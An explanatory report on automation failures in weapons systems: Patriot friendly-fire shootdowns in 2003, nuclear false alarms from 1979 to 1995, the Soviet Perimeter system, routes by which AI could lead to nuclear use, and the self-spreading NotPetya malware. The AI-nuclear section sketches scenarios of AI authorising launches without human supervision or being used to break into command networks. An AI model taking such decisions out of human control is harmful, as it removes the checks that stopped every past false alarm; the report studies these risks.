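John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. He recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would have fired only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

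Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against the Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war trusting that mode too much. He mentions anecdotal reports of wartime near misses in which it misidentified friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 the Army's written guidance made automatic engagement the default. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that for 12 years officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

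### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at 17,938 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

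The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and would have been aimed at the battery itself. It based this on how the jet was moving and the lack of a friendly IFF reply. The programmed flight profile was very broad because it covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet beginning its descent matched it. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

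A correct reply to the encrypted IFF query (Mode 4) would have prevented both the label and the attack. The aircraft's IFF equipment had passed a check on the ground, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado replied to any query during the mission. It suspected a power failure that the cockpit warnings would not show. There were procedures for aircraft with broken IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the fault.

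The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board said the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was poorly connected, but a human crew still launched the missile.

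That crew had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, the IFF query had brought no answer, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been fatal if the missile had been real, and they could not tell whether it was.

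U.S. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training, the missing codes and a flight route that did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. The British explanation is more convincing, since a transponder failure is foreseeable and this one was fatal only because the other safeguards were weak or absent.

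### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This precaution, which let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to shoot, contributed to the next mistake.

On 2 April two U.S. Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when Patriot missiles hit one of them near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came off standby. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, where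 there was no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

Central Command's summary describes the start differently, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which recorded a missile track. Seconds later a battery nearer the front detected the jet, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident, because they treated the reports as independent confirmation. But two radars of the same type, running similar software, are likely to make the same error about the same object.

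The two accounts also differ on the order to fire. The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered two missiles launched, which sounds deliberate. In the passage of the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. If he is right, a person gave the order that launched the missiles without knowing it would do so. In that case, the standby switch had turned a command to prepare into a command to shoot, and only someone who remembered which mode the batteries were in could have known this.

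An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told reporters that he did not hold the operators personally responsible.

### Rare missiles among many friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. It counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though its figures work out to about 4,556 to 1. With so many friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very small error rate can kill friendly crews.

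Suppose the system correctly labels all nine real missiles and wrongly labels each friendly flight as a missile with probability *e*. The expected number of false labels is 41,000*e*, and their share of all missile labels is 41,000*e* ÷ (41,000*e* + 9).

| Error rate per friendly flight | Expected false labels | Share of missile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
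| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights correspond to the row for 1 in 20,500. Patriot left friendly aircraft alone on 99.995 percent of flights, but nearly one in five of its engagements was against a friendly aircraft. The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000 flights to bring that share below 1 percent. An operator who has heard that the system is almost always right may not realise that this claim describes how it treats all aircraft, and that a missile label on the screen is much less reliable.

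The calculation is crude because a single flight could pass several radars. With some 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per sighting was even lower. The risk also varied between flights. A Tornado with a dead transponder, descending towards a battery without the right codes, was in far more danger than an average flight. Planners can look for such flights in advance. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to Mode 4. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4 after it performed poorly in many training exercises.

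Base rates also depend on the kind of missile. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles in 2003, though rarely. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot system classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and if an enemy has few or no missiles of that kind, nearly every such classification will be false. The British board made essentially the same point when it complained that the classification criteria were generic.

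Sources count the engagements differently. Hawley counts 11, adding the two jets to the nine missiles, although he describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements. Central Command told Arms Control Today that Patriot had destroyed nine missiles and had not engaged another six because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Defense Science Board was sure of eight of those nine successes and judged the other probable. It also listed three friendly-fire incidents, because it included an American aircraft that had fired on a Patriot battery. If the six missiles that were not engaged count as enemy flights, the ratio falls to about 2,700 to 1, which does not change the argument.

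Making Patriot slower to fire would increase the risk from missiles. One missed Scud killed 28 people in 1991, while the two mistaken shots of 2003 killed three. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force required its approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this. The restriction did no harm only because no more missiles came. Better information avoids this trade-off, since a working IFF reply protects a friendly jet without delaying a shot at a missile.

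### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study that followed.

He concluded that the Army had misunderstood how automation changes an operator's job. Someone who supervises a system instead of controlling it by hand mostly watches, loses practice and track of what is going on, and then has to grasp an unusual situation in seconds, which people do badly. Supervising also takes more expertise than manual control, because the supervisor must know how the software produces its results. Yet after 1991 the Army had cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Trainees learned set drills, which made them "brittle" in the same way as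 the software, handling familiar cases reliably and ambiguous ones poorly.

Hawley argues that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained. The crew may have the authority to refuse a shot, but they will approve whatever appears on the screen if they don't know enough to question the system's label for a target. Hawley observed that officials considered a requirement for human control met if there was "a warm body" at the console. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

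Hawley had set out these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. An investigator who read it after the shootdowns told him that it had predicted everything that happened. The paper is good evidence that these kinds of errors were foreseeable, though Hawley concedes that his field is weak at predicting when they will occur or how many there will be. It does not show that better training would have saved the Tornado. The British board described the Patriot crew as "fully trained", but in the one minute they had, they had no reason to doubt the system's classification of the aircraft as a missile. A more expert crew might have known how broad the missile criteria were, or held fire a little longer, but they would still have had no IFF reply and only a weak link to headquarters.

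Automation bias is a fairer criticism of the Army than of the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had little evidence to contradict the system. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the laboratory's assessors were similarly careful not to blame the crews too much, and traced the failures to decisions that software engineers, trainers, testers and commanders had made years before.

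After the 2003 incidents, the Army added checks before a decision to fire, taught trainees to question the system's classifications and built the incidents into their exercises. In 2017 Hawley judged these changes insufficient, because training had not become much longer and the Army still moved operators on before they were proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley still wanted to keep automatic mode, because a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once could not cope without it.

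### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues used Patriot and Aegis to show that two organisations can run similar machines very differently. Both systems can identify tracks and fire by themselves, or leave either job to people. The Army made automatic engagement its default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track, even when the software was doing the same, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues used USS Vincennes, whose crew overlooked correct data from Aegis, as their example of how the Navy's greater reliance on people could fail.

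They published this comparison in November 2024, a month before USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets. The Navy's investigators found an over-reliance on technology there that was close to what Hawley had described in the Army. The cruiser's larger team also did not provide the check described in the comparison. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him recover it, as quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

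The contrast was already weaker than it appeared. The same Navy manual told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that gave no IFF reply, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot crew with a minute to decide followed much the same rule in 2003. The two services may differ less in the last seconds before a missile could hit than when they have time to investigate a doubtful track.

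A few shootdowns over several decades are too little evidence to judge which approach is safer. In 2003, Patriot was defending against ballistic missiles beneath heavy friendly air traffic, while the Navy's two cruisers faced different threats at sea. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked and correctly left alone, which Kahn and colleagues don't report.

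## False alarms of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1995

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles, like Patriot crews, have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false one, but their mistake could start a nuclear war rather than bring down one aircraft. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems produced four well-known false alarms. Each time, people recognised the error before anyone launched a weapon. Declassified records describe the two American alarms in detail. Public knowledge of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 comes mostly from participants' later accounts, so the details are less certain.

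### How early warning works

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. American satellites watch for the heat of the rocket motor and should detect either kind shortly after launch. Ground radars then track the missile itself. In their Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this double detection critical to the design. Satellites and radars measure different things, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

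Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, combined the readings. NORAD sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All four posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so duty officers could compare NORAD's message with the sensor data.

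When a reading was doubtful, the duty officers discussed it in a telephone conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

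A president would have had perhaps three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One of the four conferences began in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide at the White House, at 4 a.m. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

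Leaders feel pressure to decide quickly because an attack could destroy their land-based missiles before they can launch them. In the late 1970s, American planners added an option to launch these missiles while enemy missiles were still in flight. Odom objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019). He also pointed out that the missiles launched in response would hit "empty Soviet silos".

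### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a mass Soviet missile attack, and the same warning appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The data came from a simulation. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings said that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead describes test software whose output somehow reached the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

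The satellites and radars had detected no launches. NORAD's officers later told Senator Gary Hart that, almost from the start, they had thought the alarm was very probably false. They took three minutes to recognise and correct the error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Ten fighters still took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

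The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a White House official who later became director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

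Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the fault behind it produced numbers made of twos and zeros, such as 2,200. However, the figure of 250 and the exercise tapes do not fit the June date.

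### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the resulting false alert on 3 June.

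| Minutes after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command: 2 missiles, soon 200; other posts: none | |
| Under 2 | | Strategic Air Command sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The senior duty officer calls a conference |
| Soon after | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed | The officer upgrades it to a threat assessment conference; NORAD reports no attack |
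| 32 | | The conference ends; Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to reject the numbers. The sensors showed no launches, the counts did not develop as an attack would, and different posts had different figures. Officers recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes, but by then the bomber crews had their orders. No bomber left its parking place. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon. The Pacific Command's own command aircraft took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

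NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers NORAD was sending. They ran the equipment again in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Technicians had installed a program change after the first alarm to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error at once. Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

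NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting crews. The diagnosis was still incomplete in July, when Brown reported that technicians could not get the suspect chip to fail again.

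### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Soviet ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed, and as far as the public record shows, the response went no further. The system had probably misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

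Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to accept the warning although the radars showed nothing, the political leadership would have had to order a launch, and officers would have had to carry it out. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single warning system could have triggered a nuclear strike. That is a plausible account of the procedure, but the mission had an interest in making the system sound safe.

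A worse outcome was also possible, because Soviet leaders who expected an American first strike might have accepted weak evidence of one. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The World describes a war scare that began two months after the alarm, in which the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on alert.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three later steps had a one in five chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of all three going wrong would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Removing that risk of nuclear war would have been an enormous service, but war would still have been very unlikely without Petrov. The risk would have been higher if fear had affected everyone at once, because the steps would not have been independent. The evidence supports the claim that he made war less likely, but not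 the claim that war would otherwise have happened.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising off the coast of northern Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners feared that such a missile could open an attack by exploding at high altitude and blinding their radars.

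The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. He consulted his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Russian forces launched nothing. Yeltsin's remark shows that the alarm went higher up the chain of command than either American one, but it does not show that he came close to ordering a strike.

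The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the message did not reach the radar crews. The alarm ended after the same radar had tracked the rocket for longer.

### Luck and layered checks

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people caught the electronic errors. A week after the first June alarm, Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that the computer performed only a "burglar alarm function" and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, went further and assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. He also pointed out that starting engines on the ground was a much smaller step than keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly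 in the air, as in the 1950s and 1960s.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan treated the alarms as normal accidents of a complex system. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the system was so fragile.

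Sagan worried that a false warning might coincide with real missile launches, and this was quite possible. In March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the false numbers had appeared that night, officers checking the sensors would have found real launches.

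The records also support Sagan's argument about organisation. Before November 1979, NORAD asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable and said the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately about the November alarm, the United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

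The defenders are right that these American alarms were several decisions away from a launch. They also have some evidence that NORAD learned, since it sent up fighters in November but not in June. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile officer, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alert measures. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from the mid-1980s, also reported that false events had continued. But a few successful checks in peacetime are far too little evidence for Brown's claim of "no chance". The checks worked because officers had sensor data that the fault did not affect, and because there was no real launch at the same time to confuse them.

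Making people more sceptical of warnings also carries a risk. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Officers had spent much of the June alarm looking for the source of the error, so Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

### What survival proves

Nobody launched a weapon in any of the four cases, but that count says little about how large the risk was. Suppose each alarm leads to a launch with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* alarms all pass without a launch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

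*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For four alarms, the bound is about 53 percent. Even if each alarm had had a 50 percent chance of ending in a launch, there would have been a 6 percent chance that none of the four did. The bound is how high the risk could have been without making the record very surprising, not an estimate of the risk.

| Alarms counted | *n* | Upper bound on launch risk per alarm |
|---|---|---|
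| The 1983 alarm alone | 1 | 95% |
| The two American alarms | 2 | 78% |
| All four | 4 | 53% |
| A hypothetical hundred | 100 | 3.0% |
| American conferences on possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2.0% |

Even 100 harmless alarms would not rule out serious danger. If each alarm carried a 3 percent risk of causing a launch, the chance of at least one launch in the next hundred alarms would be 95 percent.

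The bound depends as much on which events are counted as on the formula. Counting the 147 conferences makes the bound much lower, but officers dismissed most of those detections quickly, so the average is weak evidence about a convincing alarm during a crisis. Of the four alarms, the one in 1983 came closest to those conditions, but a single case can rule out almost no estimates of the risk.

The alarms were not independent either. The errors of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 came from one device, and the last occurred while NORAD was looking for the cause of the others. GAO counted 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, said that officers had kept the response below that level. The cases are also linked because people who have just lived through one false alarm will treat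 the next differently. The American and Russian systems had different sensors and procedures, so using a single value of *p* for both is a simplification.

People who came through the period would count zero launches whether it had been very dangerous or safe. The count is therefore weaker evidence than the details of each case, such as how many people would have had to be wrong and what other information they had. Those details suggest a risk far below 53 percent for the American alarms, but they do not yield a precise figure.

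### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, so that its missiles would still be launched. According to the National Security Archive, which draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the system required conditions such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the political and military leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to missiles in their silos.

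By this account, Perimeter detected an attack and transmitted orders automatically, but kept a human in the loop between the two steps. Maas and colleagues similarly describe a semi-automatic system with a few operators, which the leadership would switch on during a crisis. This evidence doesn't support the popular picture of a machine that could destroy the world without anyone's approval. But the officers would have been cut off from their superiors and would have had little information besides the system's own readings. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

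Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence how much of this is still true. The National Security Archive thought that only declassified Russian records could settle how Perimeter had developed. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the U.S. State Department, says only that the system "reportedly" allows some automated operations.

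Such a system could in principle make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether the reported missiles arrive. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based equivalent for the United States because attack times were shrinking. Luke O'Brien replied that it would be a "recipe for disaster", partly because a conventional war could destroy sensors early and leave the AI with little data. His objection is strong because Perimeter's conditions included silence from the leadership, which broken communications could also cause.

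### Six routes from AI to nuclear use

An automatic launch system is only one of the dangers that Maas and colleagues see where AI meets nuclear weapons. They describe six:

1. A state could let AI authorise launches or choose targets without human supervision.
2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. Leaders might also rush because they overestimate what a rival's AI can do.
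3. AI could fail in systems around nuclear command, such as power grids, intelligence networks or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. Disinformation made with AI could mislead leaders, and a third party could use it to provoke a war between two nuclear powers.
5. Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command networks. A government could also mistake an attack on a network that serves conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones.
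6. AI could help a state find hidden forces such as nuclear-armed submarines. The submarines' owner might then fear losing them and strike first, and rivals might hurry unsafe AI into service to keep up.

Maas and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They found few states seriously interested in handing launch decisions to AI. They also cite a technical obstacle, the shortage of reliable images for training a system to recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers.

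The earlier alarms make some of the indirect routes easier to believe. The chip that failed in 1980 was in a device that relayed messages, not in the computer that analysed the sensor data. In November 1979 simulated missiles appeared on the live screens by accident, and an intruder might put them there on purpose. An attack that also altered the sensor displays would be more dangerous than either American alarm, because officers relied on those displays to check the warnings.

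### How AI could lower the risk

McDonnell and colleagues see four areas in which AI could help: preventing accidental or unauthorised use of weapons, making nuclear forces harder to destroy, giving leaders more time, and calming a crisis. Earlier detection or faster analysis could have given the officers in 1983 and 1995 a few more minutes. Some of the writers they review think AI could reduce false warnings. One of them, Jaganath Sankaran, suggests a system that would produce arguments against launching when everyone fears an attack.

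An AI program trained on decades of sensor readings might well recognise sunlight on clouds or a research rocket. Training it to recognise a real attack is harder. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to use simulations. Every nuclear attack warning so far has been false, so a program that labelled every warning false would be right about all past cases but would miss a real attack. The program would also have to use different data from the system it was checking, or both could make the same mistake.

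According to McDonnell and colleagues, two common American aims for AI in nuclear operations are to give leaders more time to decide and to get better at destroying enemy nuclear forces before they are used. If the United States succeeds in the second, Russian or Chinese leaders may feel that they have less time to decide.

### AI in nuclear forces today

Published evidence suggests that AI is used in many supporting roles. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Her American examples include planning maintenance for the B-52 bomber, managing the warhead stockpile and using OpenAI's models at national laboratories. She also lists a nuclear command and communications system as one area where AI may already be in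 use.

China has put AI into missile guidance and into radars and early-warning platforms, which are more relevant to false alarms. There, Saalman describes its purpose as decision making and situational awareness, terms that could cover anything from filtering out noise to recommending a response. China is also thought to be developing early-warning satellites, and AI could help it sort their data faster. In India, Saalman found AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles, but most of the country's official material concerns conventional forces and border security.

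None of the uses in her summary lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the United States and China affirmed in 2024 that people should control that decision. Researchers have tested language models in simulated nuclear crises, but that is not evidence that any government uses one for this purpose. The survey can't rule out secret uses. The United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, so its longer list of uses may partly reflect greater openness.

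McDonnell and colleagues reported in 2023 that Russia's military was developing AI for early warning, command and missile defence, partly because it feared that better American weapons would threaten its ability to retaliate. Russian military writers insisted that humans should stay in the loop for nuclear operations. They also warned that an adversary could attack the AI and that design errors could damage Russia's own systems.

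## NotPetya, a state cyber weapon that spread beyond its target

NotPetya, a destructive program that appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, copied itself from computer to computer without human help and made the data on them unreadable. Once it was running, nobody had a chance to stop it, whereas officers in the nuclear false alarms had several chances to stop before anyone launched a weapon. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, and its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, two hospitals in Pennsylvania and Russia's largest oil producer.

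Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, in the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The White House agreed within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the Australian Government also blamed Russia. The Kremlin dismissed the British statement as Russophobic. In October 2020 a U.S. grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, a Russian military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The charges are accusations and do not establish guilt.

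### How it spread

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, a program for filing taxes. About a million businesses used it, 80 percent of those in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021). The attackers broke into the small company that made M.E.Doc and hid their code in its routine updates, which customers' computers downloaded as usual.

From there it spread in two ways. One used a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The U.S. National Security Agency had built the tool, and thieves stole it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but many organisations had not installed it, even after a program called WannaCry used the same tool to cause widespread disruption in May. The other method took passwords from an infected machine's memory and used them to log in to other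 machines on the network, including those with the fix, so one unpatched computer could endanger an otherwise patched network.

NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court. Recalling NotPetya would have meant finding every copy before it made others, while it was infecting more than 100 machines a second at Merck alone. Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect their global network. By then NotPetya had crippled systems in offices and ports across the world.

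The attackers could not have repaired the damage either. NotPetya demanded a ransom from its victims, and some paid. But the malware did not keep track of the codes needed to unlock the data, according to *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020).

Some victims had made themselves more vulnerable. Maersk's IT managers had warned about outdated software and a network with too few internal barriers. The company budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because the work did not count towards IT executives' pay. It also relied on about 150 servers that controlled access to the network and backed each other up. NotPetya destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. An employee carried its data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. The advertising group WPP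 lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

### A weapon that makes its own ammunition

No human approved or supervised NotPetya's attacks after its release. It fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, though its target "selection" was little more than attacking any machine it could reach.

A Phalanx gun empties its magazine in 21 seconds, which limits the damage it can do. NotPetya had no equivalent limit, because each infected computer could attack others until no reachable machines were left. At Merck, the average rate fell from about 110 infections a second in the first 90 seconds to about 48 a second over the next three and a half minutes, presumably because fewer vulnerable machines were left.

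People caused the attack by choosing the entry point and releasing the program, but automation accounts for its scale. Hackers working by hand might have wrecked a few chosen companies, but they could not have broken into 20,000 computers in five minutes.

### What it cost

Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses of eight listed companies from regulatory filings and press reports.

| Company | Loss ($ million) | What the figure covers |
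|---|---|---|
| Merck | 670 | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs in 2017 |
| FedEx | 400 | Lost revenue and repairs at its TNT Express subsidiary |
| Maersk | 300 | Lost revenue, repairs and exceptional costs |
| Mondelez | 180 | $84 million for investigation and repairs, the rest lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117 | About 1 percent of annual sales |
| Nuance | 92 | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million in repairs |
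| Beiersdorf | 43 | Apparently mostly sales delayed by a quarter |
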